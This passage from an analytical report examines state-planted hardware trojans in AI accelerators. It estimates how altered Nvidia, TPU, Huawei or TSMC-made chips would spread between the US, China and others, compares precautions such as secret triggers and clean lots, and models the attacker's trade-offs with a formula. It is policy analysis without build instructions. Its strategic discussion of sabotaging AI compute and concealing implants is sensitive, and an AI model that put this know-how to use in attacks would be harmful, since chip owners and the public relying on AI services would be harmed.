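| AMD | TSMC | Mainly TSMC | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Many buyers |
| Google (TPU) | TSMC, on Broadcom's orders | Mainly TSMC | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Google and its cloud customers |
| Amazon (Trainium) | TSMC | Mainly TSMC | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mostly Anthropic |
| Huawei (Ascend) | SMIC, earlier also TSMC | Huawei's manufacturing partners | China's CXMT, plus stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory | Chinese companies |

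A company that designs its own chip can rely less on Nvidia, but Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) notes that it still needs the same few manufacturers. Samsung also makes leading-edge chips, and Anthropic is reportedly in talks with Samsung about a custom chip. Intel wants to compete too, but its manufacturing has lagged.

Huawei is the exception because US export controls cut it off from TSMC. Its main foundry is now SMIC, China's largest, but the separation is recent and incomplete. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

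### Who ended up with the computing power

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google's share was equivalent to about 5 million H100s. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, but that figure excludes smuggled and rented chips.

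A newer estimate, from October 2026, is based on customs records and Chinese production, so it shows where chips went rather than who owns them. By this estimate, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including Chinese-made chips), and the other 18% to the rest of the world. Customs records may capture some smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

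Cloud rental complicates both estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location doesn't show who uses it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI laboratories at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An attacker who altered every chip to hit these five developers would therefore have had a spillover of more than 50%.

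### Counting the spillover

This section measures spillover in H100-equivalents, the unit used in the ownership data, whereas earlier sections mostly counted chips. If the target has a share *p* of the computing power that carries the trojan, others have (1 − *p*)/*p* trojaned H100-equivalents for each one the target has.

Suppose an attacker alters every AI chip in the world to reach the users of smuggled chips in China. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3% of the world's stock of roughly 20 million, so about 30 H100-equivalents were elsewhere for each one smuggled.

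If the target is the whole of China, *p* is larger. By the earlier calculation, China had nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or about one for every ten outside China.

| Target | What carries the trojan | Altered units the target has | Units elsewhere for each one | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of smuggled chips in China | Every AI chip (20 million) | 0.66 million | about 30 | 97% |
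| All of China | Every AI chip (20 million) | 1.9 million | about 10 | 91% |
| All of China, plus chips it rents abroad | Every AI chip (20 million) | 2.9 million | about 6 | 86% |
| All of China | Every Nvidia chip (13 million) | 1.2 million | about 10 | 91% |
| The United States | Every AI chip (20 million) | 14 million | 0.4 | 28% |

Nvidia accounts for slightly more than 66% of the world's AI computing power, or about 13.2 million H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei produced 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. If those 710,000 were China's entire domestic supply, legal imports made up the other 490,000 of the 1.2 million that China got from legal and domestic sources. Adding the smuggled chips gives 1.15 million foreign H100-equivalents in China, and the Nvidia row assumes that all of them were Nvidia's.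 The row's figure of about 10 units elsewhere for each one in China would be about 16 with the low estimate for smuggling and about 5 with the high one.

The last row applies the 72% from the import data to the stock at the end of 2025. Shared chips are much less of a problem for an attacker targeting the United States, because most of them go there.

All the rows assume that the trojan is in every chip sold since 2022. A real attacker could hardly arrange that, because it would mean compromising many chip designs over several years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the source of the data, doesn't subtract retired chips or track every designer. If chips take three months to install, about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were probably not yet running at the end of 2025. That wouldn't affect the ratios unless installation takes longer in some countries than in others.

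The October 2026 import data give nearly the same result. China has 10% of the total, so for every unit there, nine are elsewhere.

A trojan introduced this year would fall more heavily outside China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than in all previous years combined. If all 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong enter mainland China, and smugglers bring in as much as they did in 2025 (about 480,000 H100-equivalents), about 20 of this year's H100-equivalents would be elsewhere for each one in China. Spillover would be about 95%.

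### One design or a shared part

The worldwide figures don't show the large differences between chips. This table uses the same estimates for the end of 2025 to show how much of each side's computing power would have carried the trojan.

| What the attacker altered | Share of computing power in China | Share in the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | Almost none | 22% |
| Nvidia's chips | 62% | 66% |
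| Huawei's Ascend chips | 38% | Almost none |
| A circuit in every AI chip that TSMC makes | 62% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Google owned all of its TPUs, which together had the computing power of almost 4 million H100s and made up nearly 80% of its AI computing power. An attacker in China who wanted to hit Google could therefore have altered every TPU and had almost no altered chips at home. Amazon's Trainium2 is similar. You et al. estimate that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million of these chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. About half were at two sites built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi.

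Huawei's Ascend is the equivalent for an American attacker, since almost all of the chips stay in China. That may be starting to change. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) links to a report that Huawei Cloud is offering Ascend 950 computing overseas. The attacker would also need access to Huawei or SMIC, which is probably much harder for the United States to get than access to Nvidia.

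The spillover from a trojan in a merchant chip can depend on whether one counts chips or computing power. For example, the H20, H100 and H200 all use the GH100 die. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled into China in 2024, or around 140,000, were from this Hopper generation. Together with about a million H20s, they made up 29% of that year's GH100 chips, so a trojan in that die would have had a spillover of 71%. But an H20 has only about 15% of the H100's computing power. Measured in H100-equivalents, China's share was about 9% and spillover was 91%. The chip count would matter more to a spy who needs to get into many machines, while computing power would matter more to a saboteur who wants to stop the training of large models.

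A trojan in a part that several designs share, such as a licensed circuit block or a standard cell, would spread much further. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that AI accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge processor wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking chips. If someone had altered a cell that all of these chips used, about 89% of the affected wafers would have gone into other products, probably including phones used by the attacker's own officials.

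The range for China in the table's last row comes from Huawei's use of TSMC. Huawei's 2024 and 2025 output, about 600,000 single-die 910Bs and 650,000 two-die 910Cs, needed roughly 1.9 million dies. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's shell companies. Lennart Heim's estimate, mentioned earlier, was close to 3 million. In principle, TSMC could have supplied the dies for all of those accelerators, but SMIC certainly made some of them, so TSMC's real share was lower.

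Packaging is a less promising place for a shared trojan, even though TSMC controls nearly all advanced packaging capacity and the four American designers take about 80% to 85% of it. The base that connects the processor to its memory is usually silicon with wiring and no active circuits to hide a trojan in.

Memory has its own circuits, and three companies make most of it. Where an altered memory stack ended up would have depended heavily on when it shipped. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the world's high-bandwidth memory went to buyers other than the four American designers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. That fits reports that Chinese companies were stocking up before new export controls. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December. By the second half of 2025, the four American designers were taking nearly all of the supply. A trojan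 in Samsung's memory might therefore have reached many Chinese accelerators if it shipped in late 2024, but very few if it shipped in the second half of 2025.

Memory could also become a better place to attack. Nvidia is developing memory stacks with a custom bottom die that contains some of the control circuits now in the processor. Whoever makes that die will make more of the logic that handles the model's data.

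### The United States and its allies

If an American attacker had altered every Nvidia chip to reach China, most of the altered chips would have been in the United States. At the end of 2025, the United States had about eight Nvidia chips for each one in China, assuming Nvidia's chips outside China are distributed like AI chips in general.

Exposure would have varied between American companies. At most about a fifth of Google's computing power came from chips other than TPUs, while Nvidia chips provided most of the computing power at Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. A rental contract can change a company's exposure quickly. Anthropic has relied heavily on TPUs and Trainium, but in 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a cluster of Nvidia GPUs with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s.

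A trojan in every AMD MI300A chip would also have reached the US government. AMD supplied about 44,500 of these chips for El Capitan, a government supercomputer used in nuclear weapons research.

America's allies have fewer AI chips of their own, but they also depend on chips in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in 2025 that Britain, Germany and Japan, once important in supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the world's AI supercomputers. If their companies use American cloud services, damage to clusters in Virginia or Texas could affect them even if no chips in Europe or Japan were damaged.

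### China

A Chinese attacker would be in a better position if the target were the United States, because about seven times as much AI computing power has gone there as to China. But a small share of the world's altered chips can still be a large share of China's own computing power. If every Nvidia chip had contained a trojan, altered chips would have made up about 62% of China's computing power at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's figures, used earlier, gave about half, partly because ChinaTalk estimates less smuggling and more domestic production.

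A Chinese attacker could avoid most of this exposure by not altering Nvidia's chips. Altering every TPU and Trainium2 instead would have affected about 40% of the computing power of the five big American owners, and almost none of the altered chips would have been in China. The attacker would have needed access to TSMC or to the companies that help design those chips, and would have missed Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

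China's use of its own chips is growing. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, more than in the previous two years combined.

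China's exposure to a trojan in Nvidia's chips may not fall much as a result, because it also depends on how many foreign chips arrive. With Huawei's new output and no new foreign chips, Nvidia's share of the computing power in China would fall from 62% to 42% by the end of 2026. If the H200s in Hong Kong were all admitted and smuggling continued at the 2025 rate, Nvidia's share would fall only to 58%. Both figures leave out other Chinese chipmakers, so the true shares are probably somewhat lower.

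The share also differs between kinds of work. DeepSeek announced in early December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is good evidence that a leading Chinese developer can serve customers on domestic chips. If DeepSeek's Nvidia chips all failed, some of the service could presumably keep running. But the software DeepSeek released also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as TechNode notes, so the company hasn't committed to one supplier.

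The announcement was about running a finished model. Training is harder, and the evidence that Huawei's chips can handle it is weaker. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. If Chinese companies still divide the work this way, a trojan in Nvidia's chips would threaten their next models more than the services they already offer.

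This could change within a couple of years. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) predicts that DeepSeek will mainly use Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. The prediction is based on DeepSeek's release of a set of programming tools for Ascend and on pressure to build an entirely Chinese supply chain. It seems reasonable for DeepSeek, which can't buy all the Nvidia chips it wants. It tells us less about ByteDance, which has been arranging to rent Nvidia chips abroad.

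Chinese-branded chips can also contain foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, about 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory, and another 80,000 are newer chips with smuggled memory. About a third would therefore contain foreign memory, and a trojan placed in a Samsung memory stack in 2024 could turn up in a Huawei accelerator built in 2026. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. After that, Huawei would depend on Chinese memory and whatever it could smuggle, which would make its chips safer from foreign tampering but much scarcer. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it might produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028.

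Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That figure measures what an economy would lose if chips stopped arriving, not its exposure to trojans. A fleet-wide trojan mostly affects chips that have already been delivered, and most of those are in the United States.

### Taiwan and states with few chips

Taiwan makes nearly all of the exposed chips but doesn't own many of them, so the direct damage to its own clusters would probably be small. Its main risks are commercial and strategic. If customers learned that TSMC had helped alter their chips, they would want another foundry, but they couldn't leave quickly. Samsung and Intel don't have enough suitable capacity, and an analyst quoted by Axios said that a company starting to design a chip now would wait three years to get it. Taiwan also relies on the United States for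 most of its weapons, so it has more to lose from harming that country than any other. An attack on China through Nvidia's chips would put most of the altered chips in the United States. South Korea faces a similar commercial risk through Samsung and SK Hynix.

A state with few AI chips has little to lose directly. Suppose it has 0.1% of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to 20,000 H100s, with the same proportion of Nvidia chips as everyone else. If one of its agents got a trojan into every Nvidia chip, only about one altered chip in 1,000 would be in that state, so little of the spillover would fall on its own clusters.

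But the attacking state's banks, hospitals and ministries may use AI services that run in other countries. A trojan that shut down American clusters could interrupt those services even if every chip in the attacker's own country were clean. A trojan that only leaked data would leave the services running, but the attacker's own citizens would be sending their questions to altered machines, and another government that discovered the trojan might learn to read those questions.

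## Could the attacker protect its own side, and does blowback restrain it?

An attacking state could probably protect a few of its most important clusters from a fleet-wide implant. Protecting every altered chip in the country would be much harder, because most precautions either require telling more people about the implant or leave signs that outsiders could notice.

### Three kinds of harm

The trojan could act by accident on the attacker's own chips. Someone else could find it, learn how to trigger it and use it against the attacker. Or someone could expose it, and the attacker's side might then have to replace chips it no longer trusts, even if none has failed.

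A precaution against one of these harms may not prevent the others. A long trigger makes accidents rare, but it doesn't stop a laboratory from taking a chip apart. A laboratory that can't work out the trigger can't use the trojan, but it can still publish photographs of the circuit.

Exposure alone could be very expensive. By the estimates used earlier, the United States had Nvidia chips worth about 9.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia works out at roughly $28,000 per H100-equivalent, and at that price replacing all of the American chips would cost about $270 billion. It would also take about five months of Nvidia's expected 2026 output, once the company had clean masks. This is an upper limit, because owners would replace the most sensitive machines first and might keep the rest for unimportant work.

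### Four precautions

| Precaution | Whom it protects | Who must know | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the trigger secret | Everyone with an altered chip | A few designers and operators | Nothing, until someone finds the circuit or sees the trigger in use |
| Reserving clean lots | Whoever gets the clean chips | Factory staff and whoever allocates the chips | That two versions of the chip exist |
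| Blocking the trigger in software | Whoever installs the block | Programmers, perhaps at the chip's designer | Part of the trigger, to anyone who studies the block |
| Warning allies | Allies who can act on the warning | Officials and buyers in each country | That something is wrong with the chip |

An attacker who uses a secret trigger risks exposing it. Once the trojan has shut down a cluster, the target's engineers can search their records for the inputs that reached the chips just before the failure. If they find the trigger, they may be able to send it to the attacker's own clusters. A trojan's secret might in principle be as hard to work out from the circuit as the secret number behind Dual EC, but a recorded trigger could still work a second time.

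Reserving clean lots has a loose precedent in the Second World War. *Nobody But Us*, Buchanan's essay on American signals intelligence, describes how the United States kept its SIGABA cipher machines only where its own forces could guard them, with orders to destroy them before an enemy could capture them. Germany used a different machine, Enigma, so the Allies could attack Enigma while protecting SIGABA. If both sides buy the same GPU, the attacker would have to separate its own chips from the victim's at the factory.

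Seven clean lots would supply a weapons laboratory that needs 10,000 chips, if every die worked. Supplying them would take the same work as a selective implant, except that the chosen customer would get the clean chips and everyone else the altered ones. Protecting all American owners would mean keeping nearly three quarters of Nvidia's output clean. The attacker would then have a selective implant against everyone else, and would need to know where most of the chips were going.

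A software block could cover far more machines. The attacker could have its own clusters reject the input that sets off the trojan, if that input passes through software first. This wouldn't stop a time bomb. The attacker would also have to keep the block out of the standard Nvidia software, or the target would install it too. And the block would have to contain some description of the input it rejects, so a foreign spy who copied it might learn the trigger.

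Even a vague hint can now be enough to find some software flaws. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, starting from a rough idea of what it concerned. That software was open source, so anyone could read it, whereas a rumor about a foundry trojan would help mainly those with a laboratory that can examine the chip.

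A recent case involving encryption suggests that warnings to allies are hard to keep quiet. Around the start of December 2026, the NSA told the owners of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It cited discoveries by unnamed AI companies. Within days, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses (The Hacker News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*, 2026). The companies didn't say which algorithms were affected, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). The warning therefore told everyone that there were flaws to look for, without revealing what they were.

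An ally who learned of a trojan would also learn that the attacker had altered the ally's own chips. Some allies might accept this in exchange for sharing the weapon, while others might expose the trojan.

The more people who know about the trojan, the more likely it is that one of them will talk. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the secret in a given year, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance of a leak would be about 5% with ten people and about 63% with 200.

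### "Nobody but us"

American intelligence agencies have long had a similar problem with software, because their adversaries use many of the same products as Americans. The NSA has responded by looking for weaknesses that "nobody but us" (NOBUS) can exploit. According to Buchanan, the United States tries to secure communications against every method of interception except those so difficult or inaccessible that only it can use them.

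Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption flaw that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. If no other country had the computers, he argued, the agency had no ethical or legal duty to get the flaw fixed. Exclusive use of a trojan would be less secure, because an adversary who learned the trigger might need little else, while one who learned of Hayden's flaw would still need the supercomputers.

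Critics of NOBUS doubt that such advantages last. The NSA reportedly used a Windows exploit called EternalBlue for five years without telling Microsoft. One employee said that the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable if the exploit got into the wrong hands. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained and published it. Microsoft had released a patch, probably after a tip from the NSA, but hackers still infected hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers and forced shutdowns across Britain's National Health Service. The NotPetya malware also spread using the exploit. After the tampering with Juniper's firewalls became public, a former NSA operator, Jake Williams, wrote that it was time to drop the NOBUS argument, although the NSA's part in that case remains unconfirmed.

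AI is making it harder for any one party to be the only one that knows about a software flaw. According to a Microsoft presentation described in a ProPublica investigation, which Techdirt republished in August 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical bugs in the company's SharePoint software in one month. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) relays cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that companies could use AI to fix flaws before governments can exploit them. AI threatens a foundry trojan less directly, because a model would need images or measurements of the finished chip to find it.

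### How the US decides what to disclose

The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for spying and cyberattacks. It dates from 2010, but the public learned of it only in 2014. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works. The agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation. Other agencies have five days to say how disclosing or keeping it would affect their operations, and if they can't agree, they vote. If the process's review board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. The board reconsiders the flaws it keeps every year, or sooner if it learns that someone else is using them.

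The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government [Charter]* also allows the agencies intermediate options. They can tell certain organizations how to protect themselves without identifying the flaw, or warn allied governments at a classified level. These options resemble two precautions that someone who has planted a trojan could take.

The government says it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews, but outsiders can't check this. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for fiscal 2023. Ten of those were flaws the government had considered in earlier years and, according to Zetter Zero Day, had voted to keep secret. The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws that remain secret. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated that the NSA's whole stock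 was probably only dozens (Fortune, 2016).

There is a serious case for keeping some flaws secret. The White House's cybersecurity coordinator called immediate disclosure of every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament" in a statement reproduced by Sauter (2017) in *Document*. He added that American disclosures probably wouldn't close the holes that adversaries were using. Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, two former intelligence employees, strongly opposed calls to disclose every flaw after a short time.

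The process would probably not stop the US government from planting a trojan. It covers flaws that are both newly discovered and not publicly known, as the law firm Wiley notes in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, and an agency doesn't discover a trojan that it planted. Flaws that an agency buys under a nondisclosure agreement are also exempt, and a president can change the process because it is mostly policy, not law. If American officials found someone else's trojan in an Nvidia chip, the process would seem to apply, since the coordinator's statement mentions hardware as well as software. But the main reason to disclose a flaw is that the manufacturer can fix it, and Nvidia could not remove a circuit from chips it had already sold.

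Healey and Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process must change because of the expected flood of AI-discovered flaws.

### The case that shared dependence restrains an attacker

Suppose American officials are considering putting a trojan in every Nvidia GPU, to be triggered in a war with China. The United States would have about eight altered chips for each one in China. If Chinese engineers found the trojan and learned the trigger, they could keep the discovery secret, move their most important work to Huawei chips and wait. The trojan would then be more useful to China than to the United States, which might not know that China had found it.

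The officials could watch for signs of this. In a paper written after the Shadow Brokers leak, Healey thought the best defense of the NSA's decision to keep certain flaws in network equipment secret was that it may have been monitoring whether others knew about them, and could then have told the manufacturers in time. With a trojan, the same warning would come too late for a patch, and American owners would have to isolate or replace their chips while China could strike at any time.

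The risk would also last for years. Before the chips were made, the officials would have to be confident that no foreign laboratory would find the trojan while the chips were in use and that no future employee would leak the trigger. A cautious government might well decide that no plausible gain from an attack on China was worth risking most of its own AI industry.

### The case that it does not

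A dormant trojan with a well-chosen trigger does almost no harm to the attacker's own machines in daily use. Unlike the target, the attacker knows the trigger and can quietly protect its most important machines before using it.

The trojan also only has to stay secret while the chips are in use. Zetter Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study of one set of software flaws, which generally lasted seven years or more before someone disclosed or accidentally removed them. That may be longer than most AI chips remain in use. The study was done before AI models became good at finding software bugs, but a foundry trojan could be harder to find than a software flaw.

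A state at war might accept heavy losses if its enemy lost more. Some states also have very little to lose. Buchanan writes that North Korea, which depends little on digital systems, feels no tension between exploiting systems and securing them, and that Russia may have reason to be similarly cavalier.

EternalBlue is the best evidence against relying on blowback to restrain an attacker. The NSA apparently knew that the flaw exposed its own country's military, but kept it secret because the intelligence was so valuable. However, the agency could count on Microsoft to release a patch if the secret got out. Nobody can repair a circuit that way, so the case is weaker evidence of how officials would treat a hardware trojan.

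Relying on the same chips as its targets probably restrains the United States from altering every Nvidia chip, and restrains China to a lesser degree. It should have little effect on a state with few chips. Such a state may be willing to plant a fleet-wide trojan, but it would probably find it harder than the United States or China to get one into TSMC or Nvidia.

### Comparing the plans with a formula

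A simple formula shows how these considerations trade off:

*E* = *q·c·V* − *r·s·L*.

*E* is the plan's expected value to the attacker. The first part is the expected gain, where *q* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *c* is its coverage, and *V* is the value of disabling all of the target's AI chips. The second part is the expected loss from the trojan disabling the attacker's own chips, where *r* is the chance that this happens, *s* is the share of the attacker's computing power that carries the trojan, and *L* is what the attacker would lose if all its chips failed.

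The values in the next table are invented, but the fleet-wide figures for *c* and *s* are close to the earlier estimates for Nvidia's chips. The attacker has more AI chips than the target, so *L* is three times *V*.

| | Selective implant | Fleet-wide implant |
|---|---|---|
| *q*, chance of success | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *c*, coverage | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| *V*, value of disabling the target | 100 | 100 |
| *s*, attacker's exposed share | 0.01 | 0.65 |
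| *L*, loss if all its chips failed | 300 | 300 |
| *E*, expected value | 6 − 3*r* | 30 − 195*r* |

If *r* is 5%, the fleet-wide implant is worth about 20 and the selective one about 6. If *r* is 20%, the fleet-wide implant is worth −9, while the selective one is still worth more than 5. The two are equal when

6 − 3*r* = 30 − 195*r*,

which gives *r* = 24/192, or 12.5%. Above that the attacker should prefer the selective implant, and above about 15% the fleet-wide one is worse than doing nothing. The calculation uses the same *r* for both plans, although a fleet-wide implant is probably more likely to cause harm at home. This hardly matters, because so few of the attacker's chips carry the selective trojan. If that trojan could never cause harm at home, the preference would still flip at 12.3%.

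The 12.5% risk covers the whole time the chips are in use. Over five years, that is only about 2.6% a year.

The answer depends heavily on the ratio of *V* to *L*. The next table changes only those two values, which are again invented.

| Attacker | *V* | *L* | Value of *r* at which the preference flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 300 | 12.5% |
| Much more dependent on AI | 100 | 1,200 | 3.1% |
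| At war, so disabling the target is worth more | 300 | 300 | 37.5% |
| Owns very few chips | 100 | 3 | Never |

In the last row, the attacker prefers the fleet-wide implant even if harm at home is certain. A country with few chips has a small *L*, though its *s* can still be large because most of those chips may be Nvidia's.

The formula assumes that the attacker is certain to carry out the attack. But the war may never come, while the altered chips can cause harm at home from the day they are installed. If there is only a 10% chance that the attacker ever uses the trojan, and *r* stays the same, the expected gain from each plan falls to a tenth. In the original example, the attacker's preference flips at an *r* of 1.25% instead of 12.5%. This considerably strengthens the case for restraint, at least in peacetime.

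The formula also omits the loss from exposure when no chips fail. Suppose the trojan has a 20% chance of being exposed, and the attacker's side would then lose 65 units to distrust and replacement. That reduces the value of the fleet-wide implant by 13 units. It might reduce the value of a selective one by nearly as much, because owners who read about altered lots wouldn't know whether theirs were clean. If the reduction were the full 13, the selective implant would be worth less than doing nothing, while the fleet-wide one would still be worthwhile for any *r* below about 9%.

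The formula also leaves out retaliation and harm to allies. Spying would require a different *V*, because the aim would be to collect information, not disable anything. The formula also makes gains and losses proportional to the number of chips affected, but either side could respond to losing 60% of its chips by moving its most important work to the other 40%.

Finally, the people who decide to attack may not bear the losses. If an intelligence agency gets the credit for a successful attack, while cloud companies own most of the domestic chips that might fail, the agency may underestimate *L*. In the original example, an agency that counted only a tenth of the loss would prefer the fleet-wide implant at any value of *r*.
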